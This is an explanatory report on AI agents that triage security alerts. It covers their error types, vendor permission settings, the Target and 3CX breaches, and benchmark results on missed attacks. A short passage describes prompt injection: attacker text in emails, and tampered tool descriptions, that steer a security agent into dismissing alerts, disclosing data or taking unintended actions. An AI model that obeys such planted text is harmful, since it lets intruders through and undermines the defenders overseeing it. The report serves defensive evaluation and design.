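# When AI security agents make wrong decisions: how errors let attackers in, and how to limit the damage

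## What security agents do and how their mistakes help intruders

A security agent is an AI system that uses a language model and software tools to investigate security data, then makes a decision or takes an action. It takes over work from the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. Most of that work starts with an alert, a short record of activity that might be an attack, and the SOC must decide whether each alert matters. A misfire is a wrong decision by a security agent, whether the agent erred by itself or an attacker caused the error.

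### From alert to containment

Suppose an employee in a finance department opens an email attachment. The document starts a command-line program, which runs an encoded command and contacts a server that no machine in the company has contacted before. The laptop has endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which reports suspicious activity and can block it or cut the machine off from the network. The software raises an alert.

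The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects security logs from across the organisation, including the mail server, the firewall and the sign-in service, and makes them searchable. The SIEM also has its own detection rules, which raise further alerts when they match a pattern in the logs. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 security practitioners for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Among those who answered the question, 86% named endpoint alerts as a trigger for a response, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 77% reports from users.

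The first decision on the alert, called triage, is whether to dismiss it as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst. The alert alone is seldom enough to decide, because administrators also run encoded commands, for instance to install software on many machines at once. Telling an intruder from an administrator means checking who sent the attachment and who else received it, whether the employee's account has since signed in from an unfamiliar place, and whether other machines have contacted the same server. If the findings suggest an intruder, the SOC moves to containment, which means trying to stop the intruder, for example by isolating the laptop, disabling the account or blocking the server's address at the firewall.

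An agent that dismisses an alert belonging to a real attack has missed an attack (a false negative). Its miss rate is the share of attack-related alerts that it dismisses. An agent that treats harmless activity as an attack has raised a false alarm (a false positive). Security products also use "false positive" as a verdict, which causes some confusion. An agent that gives an alert this verdict has judged that the detection tool was wrong and dismissed the alert, so if the agent is mistaken, it has missed an attack.

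### What an agent adds to a script

Companies automated parts of this sequence well before language models. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks, which are scripts of fixed steps. A playbook might look up the server's address in a list of known malicious ones, block it if it is listed, and otherwise open a ticket. According to *Agentic Automation*, part of the documentation for Google Cloud's security operations product, this approach gives control because the playbook's author defines every step and outcome beforehand. But playbooks work poorly in cases the author did not foresee. The address of a server that an intruder rented yesterday will not be on the list, and if the lookup service is down, the playbook has no fallback unless someone wrote one.

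An agent works in a loop instead. An engineer at the security company Palo Alto Networks describes the loop in *Cortex AgentiX* as "take a step, examine the evidence, and decide the next step". The model runs a search, uses the result to choose the next one, and stops when it judges that it has enough evidence. It decides what evidence to collect and when to stop afresh for each alert, whereas a playbook's author decides both in advance for all alerts of a type.

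Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how one product investigates an alert. By default, the agent waits five minutes after the alert for related events to arrive. It then reads the alert's details and metadata, and ends the investigation if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it checks in parallel the reputation of the addresses and files, when the organisation first and last saw them, and the chain of processes that led to the suspicious command. It looks for gaps in its findings, draws up a new plan and searches again, and can repeat this several times. Finally, it gives a verdict, a confidence level and a written explanation. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

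Many steps do not need a model. Elastic, a company that makes a SIEM and runs agents in its own SOC, recommends an ordinary query wherever only a variable or two changes from case to case, because a query is faster and cheaper. Its triage pipeline combines a dozen smaller workflows, many of them plain lookups, with three agents, only one of which can run searches.

This flexibility makes agents less predictable than scripts. A script takes the same path whenever it gets the same input, so an engineer can read the playbook, list the cases in which it will fail, and fix them one at a time. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because its path depends on everything it reads along the way, down to the wording. A small difference early on, such as a search that was too narrow or a log source that returned nothing, changes which evidence it sees later. With Google's early exit, for example,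 if the first judgement is wrong, the searches that might have corrected it never run. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) grade AI systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. Systems that use tools by preset logic are at level 2, with moderate risk, while those that plan, act and reflect with little oversight are at level 3, with high risk. The scale is a classification and not a measurement, but it fits the argument that the more a system directs itself, the harder its behaviour is to predict and audit.

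The information a security agent receives can greatly affect how often it agrees with human analysts. When Elastic's agents saw little beyond the current alert, their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time. Elastic kept the same model but added its engineers' instructions for each detection rule, personnel data on the user, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. Agreement rose to 92%. That figure may slightly overstate the agents' accuracy, since analysts now see the verdict before they decide and can close a case as "AI correct" with one click. Even so, agreement changed so much with the same model that an error rate measured at one company, or under last quarter's configuration, is a poor guide to the rate at another company or under a new configuration.

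An agent's errors can be harder to notice than a playbook's. A playbook that cannot complete a step often stops or reports a fault, but an agent that lacks a crucial log may still produce a well-written paragraph with a verdict at the top. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

### Four kinds of misfire

A security agent can help an intruder by dismissing a real attack, acting against something harmless, weakening a defence, or following an attacker's instruction.

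When an agent dismisses a real attack, the intruder gains time, because a closed alert leaves the queue and nobody has a reason to reopen it. Even a short delay can matter a great deal. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days, and more recent comparable activity that spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. An intruder may also benefit from a detection rule's history of false alarms. If 48 of the rule's last 50 alerts were harmless, an agent that knows this will usually be right to dismiss the next one, but it will also dismiss a real attack that triggers the same rule.

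When an agent mistakes something harmless for a threat, it may isolate a healthy server or disable an administrator's account. This interrupts the business, which may be all an attacker wants, and can lock out the people who would have responded to a real intrusion. While the SOC repairs the damage, an intruder elsewhere in the network is less likely to be caught.

An agent weakens a defence when it adds an exception to a firewall, silences a noisy detection rule or reconnects an infected laptop too early. The damage can outlast the alert that prompted the change, since later attacks through the same gap may raise no alert. Agents already do related work. Elastic's investigating agent suggests in its report how to tune the rule that raised the alert, and Microsoft has an agent that writes detection rules.

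An agent that follows an attacker's instruction can make any of these errors, and the intruder chooses which one and when. Attackers can do this because they write much of what a security agent reads, such as the body of an email, the name of a file or the text of a command. In prompt injection, they place text in this data that the model treats as an instruction, for example a sentence in a phishing email stating that the security team has already approved the message. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* relays a warning from Microsoft that an attacker can also tamper with the descriptions an agent uses to learn what its tools do, and so steer an authorised agent into disclosing data or taking unintended actions.

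### Why companies use agents anyway

The main reason is that people cannot read all the alerts. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and other decision-makers. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that security teams received 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 a year earlier, and left 63% of them, or nearly 1,900 a day, unaddressed. Teams still spent two and a half hours a day on triage. On its own page for the report, *2026 State of Threat Detection* (2026), Vectra AI gives the unaddressed share only as more than half.

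These numbers come from a vendor that sells a remedy, but they are broadly consistent with other figures. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper for SANS, reports more than 3,000 alerts a day and finds that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations. An unread alert is not necessarily a missed attack, and many of the 1,900 would have proved harmless.

Hiring more people does not close a gap of this size. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's claim about its agent. At half an hour each, reviewing 2,992 alerts a day would take almost 1,500 hours, or full-time work for about 187 people. An agent can work on many alerts in parallel.

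An agent's mistakes should therefore be compared with what would have happened to the same alerts without it. An agent with a mediocre miss rate is still an improvement on alerts that nobody would have opened, because it will catch some attacks that the SOC would have ignored, but it may do worse than a competent analyst on alerts that the analyst would have examined. A team also knows which alerts it hasn't read and can return to them when news of an attack comes in, whereas an alert that an agent has dismissed looks resolved because it comes with a verdict and an explanation.

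Many security teams use AI, but often informally. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, while only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. The other 43% use them outside one, often as individuals and without a consistent way of checking the output. The question covered all AI, including chat assistants and older statistical detectors, so the share that lets an agent decide on alerts must be smaller. In Vectra AI's survey, 95% of teams used AI agents or assistants to some extent, yet AI carried only 17% of the workload on average. A separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, found that 78% of organisations now use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in threat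 detection and response rose from 45% to 63%, though the survey does not show that either rise caused the other.

### What current products do without approval

Makers draw the line between automatic and approved actions in different places, and customers can often move it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* states that sensitive actions in its Cortex AgentiX product require a user's explicit approval and never run automatically. Customers partly decide which actions count as sensitive, and can mark those that change production systems, according to the company's *Key components and concepts*. An agent can isolate a computer if the user who created it has permission to do so, according to *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents*. An action that should be marked as sensitive but isn't would presumably run without approval.

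Google's triage agent investigates alerts automatically once a customer with the necessary administrator permissions has opted in, and the customer decides how to act on the verdict. In the documentation's example playbook, a false-positive verdict closes the alert if confidence is high and sends it to an analyst if confidence is low or medium. A true-positive verdict leads to remediation, such as isolating a machine or blocking a user, with no confidence threshold. A customer who copied this playbook without adding an approval step would let the agent isolate machines and block users at confidence levels too low to close an alert. TechInformed notes that Google has not published the agent's false-positive rates or detailed criteria for when containment needs a person's approval.

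Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can manage alerts but otherwise has read-only access. If it judges an alert to be a false alarm, it resolves the alert without asking anyone; if it judges the alert to be malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. This is appealing for emails that employees report as suspicious, since Microsoft says more than 90% of them are false positives in most organisations. The agent now handles other alerts too. Documentation from May 2026 lists cloud and identity alerts in preview, including possible disabling of security tools, possible log tampering, and accounts compromised after password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords against many accounts. By November 2026, Microsoft said the agent covered about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security suite. The agent can't cause an outage by isolating a machine,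 because it has no permission to do so, but it can mistakenly close the alert on an intruder who has just switched off the antivirus software.

Microsoft keeps people involved in containment. Its Attack Investigation Agent reconstructs an attack and recommends a response, such as isolating a device, and security teams approve critical actions. The agent belongs to Microsoft Perception, a platform that became generally available in November 2026 with four defensive agents and one for reconnaissance, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduces a Defender feature that acts more independently. Called vulnerability shielding, it uses AI to put temporary protection around systems with known flaws until somebody installs the permanent patch. It is still in preview but is on by default, and during an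 active attack it chooses and applies controls by itself.

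## Listing the agent's decisions and what each error would allow

Two companies that buy the same product may have agents that make very different decisions. To judge its deployment, a company therefore needs to list the decisions its agent makes and what an intruder would gain from an error in each one. It can then use the list to decide what to measure, what to attack in a test and what to forbid.

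### Drawing up the list

The agent's permissions are a better starting point for the list than the supplier's description. An agent acts through accounts in the EDR software, SIEM, mail system and sign-in service, and an administrator can look up what each account is allowed to do. The list should include every function that can change a record or setting, even those nobody expects the agent to use, because an attacker who manipulates the agent may well use them.

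The next items to list are playbooks that act on the agent's verdicts. If a playbook isolates a machine after every true-positive verdict, the agent in effect decides which machines are isolated, even if it can only read data. Features that a supplier turns on by default, such as Microsoft's vulnerability shielding, are easy to overlook because nobody in the company chose them.

Some decisions are easy to overlook, such as ending an investigation early or giving up for lack of evidence. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of triage agents that labels each alert actionable or non-actionable, and counts alerts with insufficient evidence as non-actionable. A company that automatically closed every non-actionable alert would be treating "undetermined" as "harmless". Intruders could exploit this, because they can often destroy evidence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*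 (2026), which covers intrusions that Google's incident-response business investigated in 2025, describes attackers who clear system logs.

The conditions for escalating an alert also need checking. One example rule in CORTEX treats a new user account as actionable if the account receives elevated privileges. An intruder could create an ordinary account and raise its privileges later, hoping that no other rule catches the change.

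One decision may need several rows. The same command can isolate a receptionist's laptop or the server that checks everyone's passwords, but the consequences are very different.

Filling in a row means assuming that the decision is wrong and an intruder is already in the network, then asking who would notice. "The SOC" is a poor answer unless somebody there has a reason to look.

### What an intruder gains from each error

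The table is a starting point for a typical company, and its times are estimates. DNS translates names, such as a website's, into network addresses. A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw.

| Decision | What an intruder gains if it is wrong | Who would notice | How soon | Can the SOC undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an alert | Time to carry on undisturbed | Perhaps nobody, until another alert or a warning from outside | Days to months | It can reopen the alert while the logs last, but cannot recover stolen data |
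| Resolve a reported email | A phishing message that stays in other inboxes, and an employee who now thinks it is safe | The employee, if they doubt the answer; otherwise whoever investigates the stolen account | Hours to weeks | It can delete the message and reset passwords, but not reverse what the intruder did with them |
| Silence a detection rule | Freedom to repeat a technique wherever the exception applies | Nobody, unless someone reviews exceptions | Months, or never | It can restore the rule in minutes, but must search old logs for what the rule would have caught |
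| Isolate a machine | An outage, or the loss of a server that defenders need | The machine's users | Minutes in working hours, longer at night | Usually within minutes, though the business does not get the lost time back |
| Disable an account | A locked-out employee, who may be the person on call | The account's owner, or whoever runs a system that depends on it | Minutes to the next morning | Yes, if another administrator still has access |
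| Block an address | The loss of a supplier, a cloud service or a source of security updates | Users of the service; possibly nobody, if only logs or updates passed through it | Minutes to weeks | Yes, but logs that failed to arrive may be gone |
| Change a firewall, DNS or sign-in policy | A lasting way in, diverted traffic, or sign-in with fewer checks | Many people, if the change breaks something; nobody, if it only loosens a control | Minutes, or months | It can restore the old policy, but must also find whoever came in meanwhile |
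| Apply a patch | An outage from a faulty patch, or an open flaw that the records list as closed | Users, if the patch breaks something; otherwise the next scan for flaws | Minutes to weeks | Sometimes; some patches come off only by restoring a backup |

People usually report an agent's error when it interrupts their work. Errors that remove a check, such as wrongly dismissing an alert or silencing a rule, can last longest because they interrupt no one. Yet these actions can seem the safest to let an agent take, since they don't touch a machine. A company also cannot count on finding the intruder by other means. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%.

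Undoing an error can be harder than the last column implies, because restoring a setting does not reverse its consequences. To undo a wrong dismissal, the SOC must investigate the alert again, which requires the logs. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on 661 cases that the security company handled, found that missing logs were a common problem. Cases with expired logs had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. A company with such a firewall has at most a week to discover that its agent wrongly dismissed an alert that depends on firewall data.

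### Why spies and criminals profit from different errors

How much an intruder gains from an error depends on how long they need. Investigators track dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection. Mandiant's median across all cases rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

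A spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year gains most from a wrong dismissal because the spying can continue unnoticed, whereas an outage would bring engineers to the machines the spy is using. Spies also tend to raise few alerts. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), they prefer network equipment such as routers and virtual private network (VPN) devices, which typically lack EDR. When a spy does trigger an alert, it may be the SOC's only chance to catch them for months. If the agent wrongly dismisses it, the evidence may be gone by the time someone discovers the error, since many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

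A ransomware crew encrypts a company's data and then reveals itself by demanding payment, so it only has to avoid being stopped until the encryption starts. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time. Sophos found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours after breaking in to go after Active Directory, the Windows service that controls accounts and permissions. Data left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected it. Attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. If an agent wrongly dismisses an alert at 11 p.m. or turns off a protective control for one night, the crew may have enough time to start encrypting before staff return in the morning.

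Sophos reports a median dwell time of three days across all its cases, compared with Mandiant's 14. The two companies see different victims. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of Sophos's cases. Most of its cases came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring, and the median for those was two days. Both companies' medians leave out undiscovered intrusions, so they probably understate how long the most careful spies remain.

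In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in, often with a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update, and hands the access to another group that carries out the serious attack. Mandiant found that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Google's triage agent waits five minutes by default, so it would start work after a typical hand-off was over.

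Triage is still useful, since the second group still has to find its way to the systems it wants. But an alert about ordinary malware on one laptop may be the first sign of ransomware. Kutscher advises SOCs to treat such alerts as high priority and to act before the second group starts work. An agent that ends an investigation once it has classified an alert as low risk could miss that chance. The company's list should therefore have a separate row for dismissing a routine malware alert.

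### Target, 2013

In late 2013, intruders stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retail chain Target, along with personal data on up to 70 million customers. No AI agent was involved, and people received the alerts and decided what to do about them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach in detail, though much of the account is based on press reports and outside experts.

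The intruders reportedly entered with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then installed malware on the tills to copy card data. On 30 November they put another program on a Target server to send the data out. A detection system from FireEye raised urgent alerts each time they installed a version of this program. Antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November.

*Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) relays a media report that Target's security team in Bangalore received alerts on 30 November and notified the team at headquarters in Minneapolis. The error therefore came after the escalation. In a statement quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*, Target acknowledged that its team had evaluated the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up".

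The attackers began moving card data out of Target's network on 2 December. For about two days after the first FireEye alerts, isolating the server might have stopped or at least delayed the theft. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, also considers the attack preventable and blames the company's response. FireEye's product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had not allowed it to, so automatic deletion could not make up for the mistake.

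Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice called. It removed nearly all the malware from its tills within three days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. Target could evidently act fast once it believed the evidence, but it had already lost twelve days.

Wei and colleagues cite Target as an example of alert fatigue, but Target's statement describes a team that looked at the activity and misjudged it. An expert quoted by the Inquirer thought a company of that size probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. An agent would help with that volume, but it would not necessarily have judged this activity better. The attackers had disguised their program as a legitimate product of the software company BMC. They moved the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among the traffic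 of the busiest shopping hours. An agent that checks whether activity looks normal could easily accept both the program and the transfers.

### 3CX, March 2023

At Target, the analysts underrated a genuine alert. Some customers of 3CX, whose telephone software is used by more than 600,000 organisations, went further and switched off the protection that had raised a genuine alert of their own. Intruders linked to North Korea had got into the systems that build the software, so the company's own signed updates carried a backdoor.

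SentinelOne (2023), an EDR maker, saw detections of the 3CX application rise from 22 March, and its product quarantined the installers by default. Some customers raised this on 3CX's user forum. TechTarget reports that the moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company. According to the security company Fortinet, many organisations decided that the alerts were false positives and set exceptions so that their security software would ignore the application.

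Other customers were furious that their phones had stopped working. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes a support ticket that began "You demolished my call center". Palo Alto's own researchers needed almost a day to work out what their product had blocked. Several security firms exposed the compromise on 29 March, and 3CX confirmed it the next day. Palo Alto's detector used machine learning, but people, not an AI agent, weighed the evidence and set the exceptions.

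Their mistake was understandable, because the software came from a known supplier, carried a valid signature, had run in many of these companies for years and still worked normally. A security agent would look up much of the same evidence and give it just as much weight.

Fortinet found that the malware also waited seven days after installation before fetching its final component. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records a random delay of one to four weeks. An administrator who set an exception and saw nothing bad happen for several days would have thought the exception was right. An agent can make this worse if, like Elastic's, it is given analysts' reasons for closing similar cases, because it could then use one mistaken closure to justify another.

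Fortinet's tests show why the breadth of an exception matters. Installing the 3CX application triggered one of Fortinet's rules because the program opened a network port, which the clean version also did. Fortinet considers an exception to that rule safe. A different rule blocked the final component when it tried to contact the attackers. An exception to the first rule alone would have left that block in place, but exempting the application from every rule would have removed it. The row for silencing a rule should therefore record how much an exception may cover.

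The harm to customers who set exceptions is harder to establish. The attackers chose only a small subset of infected organisations for further malware, including cryptocurrency and defence firms. Zetter notes in *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* that there was no evidence that cryptocurrency had been stolen before the attack was exposed. Palo Alto Networks writes that organisations which overrode its product "learned painful lessons", but it sells the product and names no such organisation. Most customers who made the wrong decision may have been lucky that the attackers were not interested in them.

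### How false alarms help intruders

The 3CX customers mistook a real attack for a false alarm. Actual false alarms make that mistake natural, and they also help intruders in more direct ways.

Wrong containment can cut off a defence as well as lock out responders. An agent that isolates the server collecting the company's logs leaves the SOC without the logs it needs to detect attacks, and one that blocks the address of a DNS server or a security supplier can do similar damage. An attacker who can make a harmless address look hostile may deliberately trigger the block.

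Practitioners disagree about how risky automated actions are. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One analyst considered delay riskier than a misclassification by the model, and said an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions too risky. The first analyst is probably right about an ordinary employee's account. But attackers launch most ransomware outside business hours, and if the locked account belongs to the person who would stop it, the next day is too late. The list should separate the accounts and machines that responders depend on from the rest.

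People also learn to ignore a tool that repeatedly raises false alarms. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look very much like theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. Exempting all night-time transfers would stop these false alarms, but it would also let attackers steal data at night without being flagged, and 79% of data theft in the Sophos cases took place outside working hours. A safer exception would cover only transfers from the backup server to its usual destination during its scheduled hours.

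The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed said they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegate more to language models. But the two are connected, because a company tired of false alarms will adjust its agent to escalate less, and the agent will then miss more attacks unless it has also become better at telling attacks from harmless activity.

### An invented company

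For example, suppose a company receives 3,000 alerts a day, of which 6 are attack-related and 2,994 are harmless. Its agent makes the first decision on every alert and escalates 10% of the harmless ones. The analysts therefore receive about 299 false alarms a day, plus whichever of the 6 attack-related alerts the agent escalates. The agent dismisses the other 2,695 or so harmless alerts, along with any attack-related ones it misses, which are then hard to find among them.

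The daily total of 3,000 alerts is close to what surveys by Vectra AI and SANS found. The figure of 6 genuine alerts is an assumption, and real companies will differ widely. It makes 99.8% of the alerts harmless, a little above the false-positive rates approaching 99% in some research that Wei and colleagues cite. They also cite industry reports of 40–45%. At that rate, more than 1,600 of the 3,000 alerts would be genuine every day, so the definition of a genuine alert in those reports must cover more than attacks, such as every alert that correctly describes what happened.

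The 10% is also an assumption. Wei and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.2% for CORTEX, but they say they calculated it on the alerts that the system labelled non-actionable, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Six attack-related alerts can come from fewer than six intrusions. At Target, a single intrusion triggered alerts from two security products over several days. Repeated alerts give an agent more chances to catch the same intruder, but they help much less if whatever misled it about the first alert also misleads it about the rest.

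## Measuring how often the agent dismisses real attacks

The invented company's agent makes the first decision on 6 attack-related alerts a day. Its miss rate is the share of these alerts that it dismisses. This is the most important number about the agent and one of the hardest to measure, because the misses are mixed in with correct dismissals. To measure it, the company has to give the agent alerts that somebody has already established as attack-related or not.

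### Four measures, and why accuracy misleads

Each decision has one of four outcomes. The agent can escalate an attack-related alert (a true positive, TP) or dismiss it (a false negative, FN), and it can escalate a harmless alert (a false positive, FP) or dismiss it (a true negative, TN). These counts give four useful measures:

- **Miss rate**, FN/(TP+FN). Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate.
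- **Precision**, TP/(TP+FP): the share of escalated alerts that are attack-related.
- **Negative predictive value**, TN/(TN+FN): the share of dismissed alerts that really are harmless.
- **Share sent to analysts**, (TP+FP) divided by all alerts: the work that remains for people.

Evaluations should report the miss rate together with the share of alerts the agent sends to analysts. An agent could avoid missing any attacks by escalating every alert, which would save analysts no work, or it could eliminate that work by dismissing every alert, including all the real attacks.

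Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even when an agent misses every attack, because attacks are rare. An agent that dismissed every alert would be right 82% of the time in ALERT-BENCH, a test described below, and 99.8% of the time at the invented company.

If the company's agent has a miss rate of 5%, it misses 0.3 alerts a day, or about 110 a year, and its negative predictive value is 99.99%. At a miss rate of 40%, it misses 2.4 alerts a day, or nearly 880 a year, but its negative predictive value only falls to 99.91%. Accuracy also barely changes, from 90.0% to 89.9%, because most of the agent's errors come from the 10% of harmless alerts that it escalates. At either miss rate, a supplier could truthfully advertise that the agent is right in more than 99.9% of its dismissals.

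Choosing a model by its accuracy can mean choosing the one that misses more serious threats. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) recommends a group of three language models that vote on each alert, with an accuracy of 82.8%. One of the three, GPT-4o-mini, reaches 82.6% by itself. But the group misses 29% of the serious threats, compared with 21% for GPT-4o-mini. The group raises fewer false alarms, which may be worth the extra misses, but the accuracy figures don't show this tradeoff.

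Real attacks may be even rarer than at the invented company, where 0.2% of alerts are attack-related. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The survey recommends that researchers hold the miss rate constant across tools and then compare how much work each tool saves. Only a small number of its 87 core studies tested a tool in a working SOC.

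### ALERT-BENCH

Much of an agent's job is deciding what to look up, so a good test has to leave that decision to the agent. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH for this purpose. They took a public dataset that marks which events belonged to an attack and replayed four days of its logs through a live SIEM, whose rules raised alerts. The agent, which has no access to the correct answers, receives one alert, chooses what to search for in the SIEM, and then dismisses or escalates the alert.

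The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 are attack-related. An attacker guessing directory names on a web server caused 126 of these, and scans for flaws in WordPress, a program that runs websites, caused 94. Three came from scans for other network services and two from attempts to gain administrator rights. The harmless alerts are mostly successful logins to a mail server and routine network detections.

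Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. All five used the same search tools and model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then answers. ReAct makes up to five searches and uses each result to choose the next step. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine investigates, criticises its decision and revises it. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes questions to check its decision, answers them and then revises the decision. Some of the figures below are calculated from counts and scores in the paper.

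| Method | Miss rate | Precision | Negative predictive value | Sent to analysts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 100% | – | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 99.3% | 91.8% | 10.8% | 92.6% |
| ReAct | 51.6% | 87.9% | 89.7% | 9.9% | 89.5% |
| Self-Consistency | 54.2% | 97.2% | 89.3% | 8.5% | 90.0% |
| Self-Refine | 51.1% | 62.9% | 89.3% | 14.0% | 85.6% |
| CoVe | 70.2% | 49.3% | 85.8% | 10.9% | 81.8% |

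The best method, Direct-Prompt, was also the simplest, but it still missed two in five attack-related alerts. CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed far more attacks. It caught 67 attack-related alerts, but its accuracy was slightly lower than that of dismissing every alert.

### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. They found that the agents treated searches that returned nothing as evidence of safety, and made their decisions worse by reviewing them. They also found that the agents required no stronger evidence to dismiss a case than to escalate it.

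ReAct retrieved no records for 70 of the attack-related alerts and dismissed 69 of them (98.6%). When at least one search returned something, it dismissed 30.3% of alerts. But an empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or machine name, or the relevant log may never have reached the SIEM.

A team that spot-checks its agent could overlook this fault, because most alerts are harmless and dismissing them without evidence is usually right. Across the five methods, investigations that retrieved nothing ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Those 211 are about a third of all the misses, so better searching would not have prevented the rest. The comparison also doesn't prove that the empty searches caused the dismissals, since some attacks may be hard both to search for and to recognise. But on harmless alerts, the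 dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points when the agent retrieved nothing.

More searching did not solve the problem by itself. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack-related alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The agent seems to have taken empty results as evidence that nothing was wrong, when it should have doubted its searches.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks CoVe caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved nothing new and had only reinterpreted information it already had. If a supplier says that its agent double-checks its own work, a buyer should ask for the miss rate before and after the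 check.

A dismissal needs better evidence than an escalation, because it may be the last time anyone looks at the alert. But ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Three other methods also retrieved less before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, and Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

Agents may also trust reassuring reports from other security tools too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in a related task, where language models look for flaws in C and C++ code with the help of notes from an analysis program. Falsified notes that a missing safety check was present reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models looked for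 the check and found it.

Liu and Gao also tried to correct the problem. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims that need checking seemed to work at first but failed on new code. Checking each claim in a separate request raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which may have been chance. Auditing code differs from sorting alerts, but security agents receive similar assurances all the time, for example when a reputation service lists an intruder's new server as clean. A good test therefore includes attacks that another tool wrongly described as safe.

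### AIDA

To address the three faults, Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides an investigation among four roles.

The Strategist reads the alert and decides what evidence it needs. The Executor, an ordinary program without a language model, runs the searches and adds the results to a shared record that no role can overwrite. The Executor also notes whether each search found something, found nothing or failed, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for one that found nothing. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite its evidence.

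The Adversary then receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it does not simply follow it. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or something important is missing. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a positive innocent explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case. If there is still a gap, the Judge can send the Strategist back with a specific question, for up to three rounds in all.

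In one case, the alert was for a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account in three minutes, concluded that a script was using a stolen password, and proposed to escalate. The Adversary pointed out that all seven came from one internal address and that none had failed, which fits an email program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

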